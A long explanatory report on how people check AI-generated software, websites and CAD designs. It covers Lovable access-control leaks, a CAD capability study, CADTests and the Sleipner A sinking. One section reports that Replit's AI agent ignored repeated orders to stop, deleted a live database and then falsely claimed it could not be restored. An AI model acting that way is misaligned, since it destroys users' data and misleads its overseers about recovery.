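The researchers also inspected a sample of repairs by hand. Among those that failed despite some correct edits, the most common problem (39%) was that the model had fixed all the original bugs but added a new one. Among repairs that passed the tests but included unnecessary edits, 67% of the edits changed code that was already correct and only 8% replaced the whole solution.

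The planted bugs came with tests that exposed them, so the benchmark largely does not test noticing and reproducing a fault. If the only test for the shop's checkout expected $72, it would not expose the fault to an AI asked to repair it. A person would then have to supply the pricing rule before another attempt could succeed.

Regenerating the part resembles Naur's advice to start afresh, but Naur wanted the new programmers to solve the problem themselves because that would give them a theory of the program. If an agent writes the replacement, the company gets new code but no one gains that understanding. Regeneration therefore best suits a part that people can check without knowing how it works, such as a function that converts dates.

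Workers still have to repair software by hand when the AI is unavailable, keeps failing, or cannot get the information it needs. This is slow for someone new to the program, but what they learn may help them with the next fault. A newcomer can also leave the program harder to maintain. One developer in the experiment by Borg and colleagues reorganised part of the recipe website to make it easier to understand, then admitted that the mixture of old and new structure would cause problems for the next person.

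### Do engineers lose touch when AI handles incidents?

Naur's fault-finders kept their knowledge of the monitoring system by working on it constantly. If AI agents diagnose most outages and other incidents, engineers, like Bainbridge's plant operators, will have fewer chances to learn how a system fails.

There is little direct evidence on whether this is happening. Anthropic's account of the crashing training jobs suggests that AI can greatly shorten recovery, but it describes one incident and relies on the company's own estimate of how long a person would have taken. Personal reports, such as that of the Anthropic employee who felt lost when everything broke, make the concern plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is or whether it delays recovery.

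Average recovery times could also hide the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 90 routine incidents and 10 difficult ones a year:

| | Routine incidents | Difficult incidents | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers handle everything | 2 hours each | 8 hours each | 2.6 hours |
| AI handles the routine ones | 30 minutes each | 12 hours each | about 1.7 hours |

The average recovery time falls by more than a third, but difficult incidents last 50% longer. Whether the company is better off depends on what those incidents cost. An extra four hours without a payment system may matter more than all the time saved on minor faults.

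Looking only at the incidents engineers still handle would be misleading in the opposite way. Their average time per incident rises from 2.6 hours in the first row to 12 in the second, mostly because the AI has taken over the routine cases. To find out whether engineers have become less able to repair the software, a company would have to compare incidents of similar difficulty, or time engineers on a simulated outage without AI and repeat the test a year later.

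The effect probably also depends on how engineers use AI. Eight participants in the study by Borg and colleagues found AI assistants useful for learning unfamiliar technology or code, and two used them only for that before writing the code themselves. An engineer could similarly ask an agent to explain an outage and then check the explanation against the system's records. That takes longer than approving a fix, and Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that an incomplete explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. But an engineer who predicts what the system will do next and checks the prediction will at least find out when the explanation is wrong.

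## Can people without programming training check the websites and apps they generate?

The participants in the repair experiments could read code, even if they struggled with it, but the owner of the online shop can't. She described her site in ordinary language, looked at what the AI returned and published it, which many people call vibe coding. Vibe coding has become very common. Supabase, which supplies databases for such sites, reports that people create one million new projects every week with the Swedish AI builder Lovable, one of its customers.

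### What can the owner see?

Some properties of a website are visible to anyone who uses it. Others stay hidden unless somebody carries out a particular check:

| Property | What the owner sees if it is faulty | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and text | The fault itself | Look at the page on a phone and a computer |
| A working "buy" button | Nothing happens, or an error appears | Place a test order |
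| Who can read the database | A normal page | Ask the database for other people's records |
| Whether a blind customer can use the page | A normal page | Use it with a screen reader, which reads pages aloud |
| What happens when many people visit | A normal, fast page | Simulate many visitors at once |

The owner may be a better judge of the visible properties than a programmer, since she knows what she sells and which discount comes first. She has no such advantage with the properties she can't see, and she can learn almost nothing about them by clicking through the preview, however carefully.

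### How can a page look right while anyone can read its data?

The shop's database holds names, addresses and orders. On many websites, the site's own program fetches what each visitor is allowed to see, so visitors never contact the database directly. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, compares this to delivering people's mail instead of letting them wander around the post office. On many sites made with Lovable, the visitor's browser contacts the database directly. That can be safe if the database has correct row-level security, the rules about which rows each visitor may read or change.

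Suppose a customer named Ana logs in and opens "My orders". Her browser requests her orders from the database and sends a key that identifies the site. The key is public by design, so a stranger can copy the request with the tools built into any browser, delete the part that limits it to Ana, and send it again. If the database has no rule of its own limiting who can read which orders, it returns every customer's orders. The owner can't notice this by looking at the page, because Ana sees only her own orders whether the database is protected or not.

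In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this flaw in Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He changed one request and obtained the e-mail addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and altered their requests in the same way. They found inadequate rules in 170 of the projects (10.3%), according to *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services, which strangers could have used at the owners' expense. The script never logged in or looked beyond the home page, so it could have missed other leaks.

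The flaw is listed in the US government's public vulnerability list as NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). The Spanish equivalent, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Both entries note that Lovable disputes the flaw, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. That makes the shop's owner responsible for rules she can't read and may not know about. Lovable's advice was inconsistent. Albergotti reports that in April 2025 the company told users their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but also suggested a human security review for sensitive data.

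That month Lovable also added a security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked whether a project had any access rules but not whether they were right. In May he tested Linkable again. The site now appeared to restrict logged-in visitors, but when he removed the part of the request that showed he was logged in, he could read everything in the database. He was also able to add a record stating that he had paid, which bypassed the site's payment system. A Lovable employee maintained this site and knew about the original problem. An owner who sees only that a project has passed the scan might become more confident without being any safer, much as users of an early AI assistant did in the experiment by Perry and colleagues.

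A rule can also do the opposite of what its author intended. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* reports that the researcher Taimur Khan found a reversed check in an education app that blocked logged-in users. The app's faulty access controls let people who hadn't logged in see more than 18,000 user records and delete accounts.

A later, larger scan by the German security firm Crissy Field covered 159,041 Lovable projects. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that 34,545 of them used Supabase, and that 24,664 of these (71%) returned database records without requiring a login. Not all of these were leaks, since some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public. E-mail addresses are a better sign of a leak, and the researchers could read them on 7,403 sites. One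 company's database contained more than 1,000 passport records. The two scans used different samples and methods, so they don't show whether the problem has become more common.

The figures for other builders are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with four popular tools, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*, which relies on an article in Wired, instead says that 5,000 apps had virtually no security and that 40% exposed sensitive data, which would be 2,000 apps if the 40% refers to those 5,000. Either way, most of the 380,000 items were probably harmless, but their owners had no easy way to tell whether their own were.

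### Accessibility and heavy traffic

The main standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. Some of its requirements are easy for a program to check. For example, the contrast between text and background is

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) ÷ (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. At its commonly used middle level, WCAG requires at least 4.5 for text of ordinary size. Black on white scores 21. A fashionable pale grey with a brightness of 0.32 scores only about 2.8 on white, although the shop's owner may read it without difficulty on a good screen.

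An automatic checker can also report that a picture has no text description for a screen reader to speak, but it is much worse at judging whether a description is useful. If the shop sells a black coat and a navy one and describes both pictures as "coat", the page can pass, but a blind customer can't tell which coat she is buying. A checker may also miss that an invalid voucher message appears in red on the screen but is never announced by the screen reader. An owner who asks the AI to "fix the accessibility errors" and runs the checker again could therefore get a perfect result even though some customers still can't use the shop.

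Finding these accessibility faults takes more patience than programming skill. The owner can try to buy a coat from her site using only the keyboard, then try again with her phone's screen reader. But she has to know that such tests exist, and someone who regularly uses a screen reader would notice more than she does.

Heavy traffic is more difficult to test by hand. Each time a page needs data, it occupies a connection to the database for a moment, and a database accepts only so many connections at once. The average number in use is

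connections = requests per second × seconds that each request takes.

Suppose the limit is 100 connections and each request uses one for 0.2 seconds. The shop works in the owner's preview, which has one visitor, and on a normal day, when 20 requests per second use four connections. During a sale that brings 600 requests per second, the shop needs 120 connections, so some customers get an error or a page that never loads.

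The usual remedy is connection pooling, which lets many requests share a few connections. Replit's *Development and production* explains that its live databases don't have pooling turned on by default, because most web software should manage its own pool. This default is reasonable for programmers who know to check it, but the shop's owner probably wouldn't learn that there was anything to check until the day of the sale.

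### How do people outside software check AI-written code?

Some of the closest evidence comes from people whose training lies elsewhere. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, studied scientists who write code for their research. Most worked at US universities, and 40% were student research assistants. In the summer of 2025, each described one task they had done with AI and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. The 506 usable accounts mentioned these checks, among others:

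| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 53% |
| Inspecting the output, such as a table | 23% |
| Reading the code | 19% |
| Looking at a chart it produced | 16% |
| Using automatic tests | 3% |
| Asking another person | 2% |

In most accounts, only the person who asked for the code judged it. Scientists with more programming experience didn't report doing more checks, or different ones. But those with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves to do the task, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more than the AI.

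Respondents' confidence in their own judgment wasn't clearly related to the checks they described. It rose with their confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and with their confidence that they could have done the task alone (0.30). This could mean that trust partly replaces checking, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but respondents may also have made checks they didn't mention. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's code was correct.

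The right check depends on the task. Several respondents thought that looking at a chart was enough, which is true for a change of colour, but a table of merged data can look just as convincing when half the rows are missing. One scientist dealt with this by running the code on two small files made so that the answer was easy to work out. The shop's owner does the same when she works out the price of a $100 coat on a calculator. Both checks provide evidence from outside the conversation with the AI, which asking the same AI whether the site is secure does not. O'Brien and colleagues consider such evidence more important than whether a check is formal.

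These scientists had a median of six years' programming experience, so someone who has never programmed probably checks less. Earlier research that the paper reviews also suggests this. Prather and colleagues watched beginners accept generated code without validating it, and Zi and colleagues found that novices had trouble understanding such code even when it was correct. People who program only for their own purposes have long tended to adjust code they don't fully understand until the output looks right. This can fix a crooked menu but not a faulty access rule, because the output already looks right.

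When something breaks, people usually go back to the AI. Scientists with a bug typically pasted in the error message, tried the suggested fix and ran the program again. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check, so a fix that removed the message but damaged something else could have passed. One respondent reported reading the code less as a task became longer and more complicated. If the first fix fails, non-programmers also have trouble asking for a better one, since two studies in the review found that non-experts struggle to steer an AI with their requests. A hidden fault may produce no error message, and then the owner can't tell whether a fix has failed.

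### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's AI agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing things, including eleven times in capital letters. It made changes anyway, and when some database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that destroyed the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible" in a post reproduced in SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025).

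The hidden cause was that Replit at the time used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr admits that nobody on its side had imagined this. A professional developer would probably have asked about it, because keeping the two apart is a standard precaution.

The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Lemkin couldn't restore an earlier one. This was false, and the data was recovered, but accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. An interview with Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also credits Replit. SaaStr mentions only an "eventual successful data recovery".

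The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that would undo database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, which may explain its false answer. Lemkin could get his data back without reading any code, as long as a saved copy existed and someone questioned what the agent said. For this kind of failure, an owner who has read the page about backups may be a better fallback than a programmer who hasn't.

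But backups are less useful for errors that nobody sees than for deletions, which are easy to notice. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database. If a faulty form had been saving the wrong postcode for three weeks, every available version would contain wrong postcodes. Restoring an older version also removes the orders customers have placed since, and it can't make a leaked passport number secret again.

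### Can the platform protect people who can't check?

Within days of the deletion, Replit began separating test data from live data automatically. Replit now states that its agent cannot modify the live database. When an owner publishes an update, the platform flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of the site for testing, and waits for approval. Unlike advice to be careful, these safeguards protect people who have never heard of the problem.

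It still leaves them with decisions. Suppose the agent renames the "phone" column to "mobile". When the owner publishes, Replit prompts her to confirm that the column was renamed. If she doesn't, it deletes the customers' phone numbers. A contributor to *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a discussion on Replit's user forum, complained that the company had supplied tools with "no real understanding of why or how to use them". In another discussion on the forum, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the maker of a game described "walking on eggshells" with every update, for fear of ruining players' progress. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that some owners know they are taking a risk and can't tell how large it is.

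A safe default for access control would be a database that refuses every request until a rule permits it. If the AI forgot the rule for the orders page, Ana would see an empty page and complain, whereas otherwise the fault might have stayed hidden from her. But when she asked the AI to make the orders appear, it might add a rule that lets everybody read them. A platform would therefore also have to test whether strangers can obtain private data, as Palmer's script did, and not just check that a rule exists.

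Not every company has chosen such defaults. Bolt.new, another AI builder, comes with row-level security turned off, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The same article describes a 2026 flaw in Lovable's own platform that even a careful project owner could have done little about.

Platform companies have tended to say that customers are responsible for their own settings. Masad told Albergotti in 2025 that nobody can expect novices to audit low-level security settings, and that a tool should make it hard to expose data by accident. But when Red Access published its findings, he replied that some users had set apps to public that should have been private, and that they could change this with one click, according to Highload's *Темний бік вайб-кодування*. That helps only owners who know the setting matters. Dor Zvi of Red Access said his mother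 uses Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about access roles.

There is a good case for accepting some of this risk. Spending one hour reviewing each of Lovable's million weekly projects would take 25,000 professionals working full time. Most of those projects would never get a review, and many would not exist if they needed one. A café that wants to publish its menu and opening hours may realistically have no site unless AI builds it. Such a site stores nothing private, and the worst likely error is a wrong closing time, which a regular customer will point out.

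This argument weakens once a site collects other people's data. The owner gains a site she would not otherwise have had, but a leak would do much of its harm to her customers, who can't inspect the database either. SaaStr recommends using such tools only for prototypes and non-critical applications for now. Albergotti proposes that platforms run generated apps inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do, and that anyone who takes an app out of the sandbox to build a business should accept the consequences.

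A shop owner could also leave the sensitive work to specialists, for example by letting a payment company handle card payments. That keeps card numbers out of her database, but she still has to connect the service correctly. Linkable used the payment company Stripe, and Palmer got around it by writing "paid" in the site's own records.

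## Can engineers verify AI-generated CAD models and designs?

Engineers checking a CAD model can have a similar problem to the shop's owner, who couldn't tell that strangers could read her database because her pages looked the same either way. A picture of a part shows little beyond its outside. Engineers have training and tools that the owner lacks, but each tool finds only certain faults, and someone has to know what to look for.

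### What a CAD model has to get right

A model that looks right can still be wrong in several ways:

| Requirement | A fault that a picture can hide | How to check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | A plate is 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm | Measure the model and compare it with the drawing | Anyone who can read the drawing, or a program |
| Solid validity | Two surfaces cross, so they don't enclose a possible body | Run the CAD program's built-in check | Anyone with the program, though repairs take CAD skill |
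| Fit between parts | A shaft is slightly too thick for its hole | Search for overlaps, then compare the permitted sizes of both parts | A program for overlaps, a mechanical designer for permitted sizes |
| Connections | Nothing fastens a gear to its shaft | Follow the force or motion from part to part | An engineer who knows what the machine does |
| Editability | A hole disappears when the part gets wider | Change a dimension, rebuild the model and inspect it | A CAD user who knows which features should move together |
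| Strength | A wall is too thin for its load | Calculate, simulate or break a sample | An engineer who knows the loads and the material |
| Manufacturability | A cutting tool can't reach an inside corner | Compare the shape with what the machine can do | A manufacturing engineer or machinist |

Once someone has supplied the right values, a program can quickly check a CAD model's dimensions, whether its solids are valid and whether they overlap. Other checks depend on facts that the CAD model may not contain, such as how hard a user will pull a lever or which milling machine the workshop owns. Engineers often estimate strength with finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. If the engineer enters half the real load, the program may show a comfortable safety margin for a part that will break.

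### A shaft that fits on screen

Consider a 20 mm shaft that has to turn in a 20 mm hole, or bore. On screen, both have a diameter of exactly 20 mm and seem to fit perfectly. But no workshop can cut a part to exactly 20 mm, so the designer has to state how far each diameter may deviate. For a close fit that still lets the shaft turn, designers often choose the standard combination H7/g6, in which H7 sets the limits for the bore and g6 those for the shaft:

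| | Smallest diameter | Largest diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Bore (H7) | 20.000 mm | 20.021 mm |
| Shaft (g6) | 19.980 mm | 19.993 mm |

The clearance is the bore's diameter minus the shaft's:

smallest clearance = 20.000 − 19.993 = 0.007 mm

largest clearance = 20.021 − 19.980 = 0.041 mm

If a 20 mm shaft fills 1,000 pixels of the screen, each pixel represents 0.02 mm. The clearance between the shaft and its bore is a third of a pixel to two pixels wide, too little to judge by eye. Many CAD models don't show the clearance, because designers draw both parts at 20 mm and state the size limits in notes. If an AI leaves out the notes, or gives limits that make the shaft larger than the bore, the model looks the same.

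Suppose the engineer then changes the diameter to 25 mm. H7 and g6 allow the same deviations at 25 mm as at 20 mm, so the bore should measure 25.000–25.021 mm and the shaft 24.980–24.993 mm, which leaves the clearance unchanged. In a well-built model, one dimension controls both parts. If the AI has entered 20 mm separately in each part, only one of them will change.

An overlap check would find a 25 mm shaft in a 20 mm bore. It would miss a 20 mm shaft in a 25 mm bore, which is loose enough to rattle but doesn't overlap the bore. An error is even harder to find if both parts are changed to 40 mm, because the standard then allows larger deviations and the clearance should be 0.009–0.050 mm. A model that kept the old limits would look right and rebuild without an error, but the fit would be slightly wrong.

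### How good are current AI-generated models?

In October 2026, Zou, Shen and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China published *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, a detailed test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The main tests covered 55 cases from engineering practice, and in some of them Astra only had to recognise parts or their features. When it had to build a CAD model, Astra could write and run code, inspect the result and revise it before handing it over. The researchers then checked the results independently.

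In 12 of the cases, Astra had to produce a part or an assembly, such as an engine block or a bench vise, from a written description. The researchers checked each result against a list of 8 to 12 requirements. Astra met all 129 requirements, and 11 of the 12 CAD models also passed the solid validity check.

Even so, some of these designs would not have worked properly. One, a robot gripper, met all 12 of its listed requirements, and all 47 of its parts are valid solids. Its motor is supposed to turn a small gear that moves the fingers. But the motor shaft and the gear have a 0.1 mm gap all round between them and nothing fastening them together, so the shaft can turn without reliably turning the gear. The gear needs a set screw or something similar, because even a closer fit such as H7/g6 would let the shaft turn freely.

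In another of the 12 cases, Astra modelled an impeller, a wheel with curved blades that moves a fluid. The upper parts of the main blades should reach the central hub but don't. The model still passed the validity check because the blades join the rest of the wheel lower down and the whole is a physically possible body.

Neither fault broke a listed requirement. The descriptions of the gripper and the impeller specified shapes, dimensions and positions, and so did the researchers' lists. In an additional, harder test, Astra had to design an electric helicopter from a description of what it should do. The links that should tilt the rotor blades stop about 3 mm short of the part that moves them, a fault much like the loose gear. But this time the list included flight control, and the helicopter failed three of its 12 requirements.

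The engineer who writes the list therefore strongly influences which faults are found. Zou and colleagues warn that a full score doesn't show that a design works or is ready for manufacture. Some scores also depend on calculations that assume particular loads and materials.

### Drawings and assemblies

Engineers often need to turn existing drawings into 3D models, and Zou and colleagues tested this with eight sets of drawings. In six cases, all the parts passed the validity check. Three cases involved several parts that had to fit together:

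| Assembly | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding assembly for a milling task | 4 | Fits together as intended |
| Vise | 11 | Some parts overlap |
| Six-cylinder engine | 28 | Can't be assembled because some holes for pipes and alignment are missing |

All 11 parts of the vise were valid solids, so someone who checked each part's validity separately would have missed the overlaps, which appear only when the parts are assembled.

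One of the engine's faults arose because Astra read an upside-down 6 on the drawing as a 9 and made a hexagonal head 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm. Measuring the model against the misread number would not reveal the error, because the two would match. Zou and colleagues recognised the mistake by comparing the head with the shaft, whose size they knew, on the same drawing.

Astra left two small holes out of a simple bracket. When the researchers removed most of the dimensions from the drawing and tried again, it included both holes. Less information is unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably reflects variation between attempts. If so, engineers who ask for a new version can't assume it still has the features they already checked.

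### What happens when someone changes a dimension?

In another 11 cases, Astra received the finished shape of a part or assembly and had to rebuild it as a parametric model that an engineer could edit. Astra was told that someone would later change about ten dimensions to see whether the model updated correctly. Five of the rebuilt models contained invalid solids, and the researchers didn't test those further. They made ten separate changes to each of the other six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the 11 models were valid and updated correctly after each of the ten changes.

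A close match to the original shape did not guarantee that a model would survive editing. The table compares four of the six models. The distance is the root mean square, a kind of average, between the surfaces of the original and the rebuilt model:

| Part | Distance from original | Changes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 0.0002 mm | 10 of 10 |
| Housing with several passages | 0.05 mm | 8 of 10 |
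| Flanged housing | 0.06 mm | 4 of 10 |
| Control rod shaft | 0.53 mm | 10 of 10 |

The control rod shaft deviated from its original nearly ten times as much as the flanged housing did, but it passed every editing test. In the flanged housing, increasing a depth from 36 to 54 mm filled in the opening of a hole. In the other housing, halving the diameter of a flange from 146 to 73 mm left the mounting holes outside the flange, so they disappeared.

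Some of these changes are larger than most engineers would make to a finished part, and smaller ones might have caused fewer failures. On the other hand, the researchers changed only one dimension at a time and didn't test combining changes or adding new features, which are also common in design work.

An engineer who looks in the right place after a change can easily see that a mounting hole is missing. But the change may come months after the model's approval, and a different engineer may make it. Like poor maintainability in software, poor editability causes harm only when somebody needs to change the design.

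### What Astra's own checking caught and missed

Astra's own checking clearly improved some models. Its first version of a V8 engine block met 8% of the listed requirements. The spaces for cooling water opened into a central recess, and some long passages were blocked. Astra corrected both faults, and the final version met all 12 requirements and was a single valid solid. Astra also found and adjusted moving parts that collided in a bench vise it had designed from a written description.

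A simple automatic check can find some of the remaining faults. A six-legged robot chassis met all its listed requirements, but three of its 907 solids had surfaces that crossed themselves, and it had 36 open shells, which are surfaces that enclose no volume. An engineer is unlikely to find three bad solids among 907 by eye, but a company can run a validity check on every file before anyone reviews it.

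A model could also improve on one measure and still have other defects. While rebuilding a lathe chuck, Astra reduced the model's distance from the original surface from 1.13 to 0.42 mm over four rounds, but the final version still had one invalid solid and 371 faces that belonged to no solid. Some revisions made the model worse, at least for a while. The control rod shaft's distance from the original rose from 4.5 to 5.0 mm before falling to 0.5 mm.

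Astra checked its gripper model but still left the gear unfastened, possibly because a designer who doesn't think of a requirement is unlikely to check for it. An engineer reviewing such a model would therefore add more by tracing the motion from the motor to the fingers than by repeating Astra's measurements.

These results come from very few cases, of which only three tested assembly from drawings and six tested editing. The researchers also didn't measure how much results vary when Astra repeats a task. The tasks could have been easier because many of the original designs are publicly available and the supplied files may have contained clues. For these reasons, an engineer can't use the shares to estimate how likely the next CAD model is to be wrong.

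The study also does not show how well engineers in general would detect these faults. Zou and colleagues knew that they were testing an AI, had time to look for errors, and usually had a correct model for comparison, which an engineer who asks an AI for a new design does not have.

### Turning requirements into tests

Programmers rely on test suites to catch many errors before anyone reads the code. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to CAD. A CADTest is a short program that measures a CAD model to check whether it meets one requirement. A model passes only if it passes every test in the suite.

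One request is for a disc with four holes. A test counts the cylindrical surfaces, and there should be five, one for the outside of the disc and one for each hole. In one AI-generated disc, the holes had broken through the edge and become open slots. The test counted eight surfaces, so the disc failed. This kind of test also works for designs that differ from the one its author had in mind. For example, if a request doesn't give the size of a table, a large one and a small one can both pass.

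Writing good tests is difficult because a test that every model passes is useless. Mallis and colleagues had an AI write tests from each request, then tried them on mutants, which are versions of a correct model with a fault added on purpose. If a mutant passed every test, the AI revised the tests. The process stopped when each mutant failed at least one test and the correct model passed every test, or after four rounds. It produced 5,937 tests for 200 objects, each with a vague and a detailed description.

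After the revisions, the tests caught over 90% of the mutants used to improve them. They caught 79% of new mutants for detailed descriptions, up from 64% before the revisions, and 73% for vague descriptions, up from 55%. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model has no faults because it passed every test.

The tests also helped AI systems that could run them while designing, though the gain was modest. Given detailed descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced CAD models that passed every test in 58% of cases when it received only error messages from the CAD software, and in 62.5% when it had tests of its own and a log of measurements. Newer AI systems may do better with either kind of feedback.

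Mallis and colleagues also compared the tests with human judgment. Five postgraduate researchers with relevant experience inspected 125 AI-generated models in CAD software and decided whether each met its request. The majority accepted 98 and rejected 27. The researchers measured how far the five agreed with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

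Agreement between the people judging the models, corrected for chance, was moderate (kappa = 0.53). If each person accepted about 78% of the models, as the majority did, two people would agree on about 66% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.53 would then mean that they agreed on about 84% and disagreed on roughly one in six. Most of the objects were simple shapes made from blocks and cylinders. Part of the disagreement comes from vague requests, but engineers face this problem too, since colleagues may not agree on what an incomplete specification requires.

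CADTests matched the majority's verdicts better than the other automatic measures, but Mallis and colleagues acknowledge that its results can differ from those verdicts and that no test suite covers everything. The tests also check only the finished shape, not how the AI constructed it. A shaft and bore that fit at 20 mm could pass even if only one of them would resize when an engineer changed the diameter to 25 mm. To catch this, someone would have to add a step that changes the diameter, rebuilds the model and reruns the tests.

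The tests also cover only what the request contains. If the request doesn't mention a motor driving the gear, an AI writing tests from it has no particular reason to test for a set screw. Other automatic checks cover even less. The review step in *CAD-Judge* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) only checks whether the CAD software can build a model from the AI's instructions, so a well-constructed model of the wrong part would pass.

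### Do engineers notice the faults?

Very few experiments seem to have tested whether practising engineers notice faults in AI-generated CAD models, and none covered here is comparable to those on code review. The participants in the study by Mallis and colleagues were researchers judging simple shapes, and there was no independent record of which models were faulty. So there is no good estimate of what share of faults engineers catch, or how confident they are when they miss one.

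In the closest experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that generated diagrams. The researchers made it produce errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but they found no significant difference.

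The experiment measured how much people used the AI, not whether they could find its errors, and generating a diagram is much simpler than designing a machine. Still, the results suggest two possible problems for engineers. If people rely less on an AI because of the errors they see, a loose gear that nobody notices won't make them more careful. People also may not treat a failure on an easy task as a stronger warning than other failures. Astra modelled a V8 engine block correctly but didn't fasten a gear to a shaft, so an engineer can't assume that an AI that got the hard parts right also got the easy ones right.

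Engineers can build a prototype, which gives them one advantage over someone reviewing a program on a screen. Anyone who assembled the gripper and switched on the motor would probably soon notice the loose gear. A prototype is much less useful for a part that breaks only after years of use, and a prototype of a large structure may be too expensive to build.

### A faulty analysis and the loss of Sleipner A

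The Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A was going to stand on a hollow concrete base. On 23 August 1991, crews were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for attaching the deck when it sprang a leak and sank. According to SINTEF, the research organisation that advised the investigators, a wall failed and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it.

The investigators found a serious mistake in the finite element analysis of the structure, and found that the steel reinforcement in a critical zone was not anchored well enough. Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation, and that trials on eight full-scale test sections confirmed the cause. The tricells, the points where the round cells of the base met, were too weak for their load.

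Engineers can't protect such a structure simply by making every wall much thicker. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* explains that a base with very thick walls would not float, or would be unstable under tow. Designers therefore accept a small safety margin, which leaves less room for mistakes in the analysis.

Sleipner A is a useful precedent, although no AI designed it, because people relied on a computer's results for something they couldn't test at full size beforehand. Whatever checks the design went through did not stop the base from being built. After it sank, engineers found the cause fairly quickly. *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that the platform's owner, Statoil, announced in October that design errors were responsible. The people involved evidently had access to enough expertise to diagnose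 the fault, but before the sinking they had no failed wall to guide their search.

Experience can help with that. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the accident, notes that an engineer can often predict which sections of a structure will be critical. A rough calculation can then show whether the computer's answer is plausible. Seawater exerts a pressure of about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for each metre of depth. Take, for illustration, a wall 4 metres wide and 65 metres down, with water on one side and air on the other. The force on each metre of the wall's height is

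65 × 10 × 4 = 2,600 kilonewtons.

If the wall is held only at its two ends, each end has to carry half of the total force, or 1,300 kilonewtons. If the program gives 700 kilonewtons for each end, something is wrong with the analysis, however detailed it is. An engineer can do this calculation in a minute, and it is unlikely to contain the same error as the program because it relies on the balance of forces and not on how the program divided the wall into pieces.

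Running the same program again with the same settings would have repeated the mistake. An AI that both designs and analyses a structure could similarly use the same wrong load in both steps, so its analysis would confirm its design.

Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, draws several lessons from the accident, including teaching engineers the basics of structural mechanics, coordinating early design work better with the analysis of the whole structure, and having commercial software warn users about possible errors. According to Industriminne, the builders of the replacement base relied less on a perfect analysis by adding safety margins and using much more reinforcing steel.

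### What does an engineer's signature mean?

In the United States, licensed professional engineers seal the plans for buildings, bridges and many other works that affect public safety. State rules generally require the engineer to have been in responsible charge, which means directly controlling and personally supervising the engineering work. Reviewing and sealing someone else's finished plans, known as plan stamping, is usually not enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells its members not to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence.

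This duty is stricter than approving a pull request because it covers how the design was made as well as the result. An AI can make hundreds of design decisions in an hour without asking anyone. An engineer in responsible charge of the gripper would have to decide how the motor drives the gear, or find out what the AI had decided and be able to defend it. The engineer could delegate drawing and calculation to the AI, much as engineers do with junior colleagues, but would still have to judge whether the design is safe.

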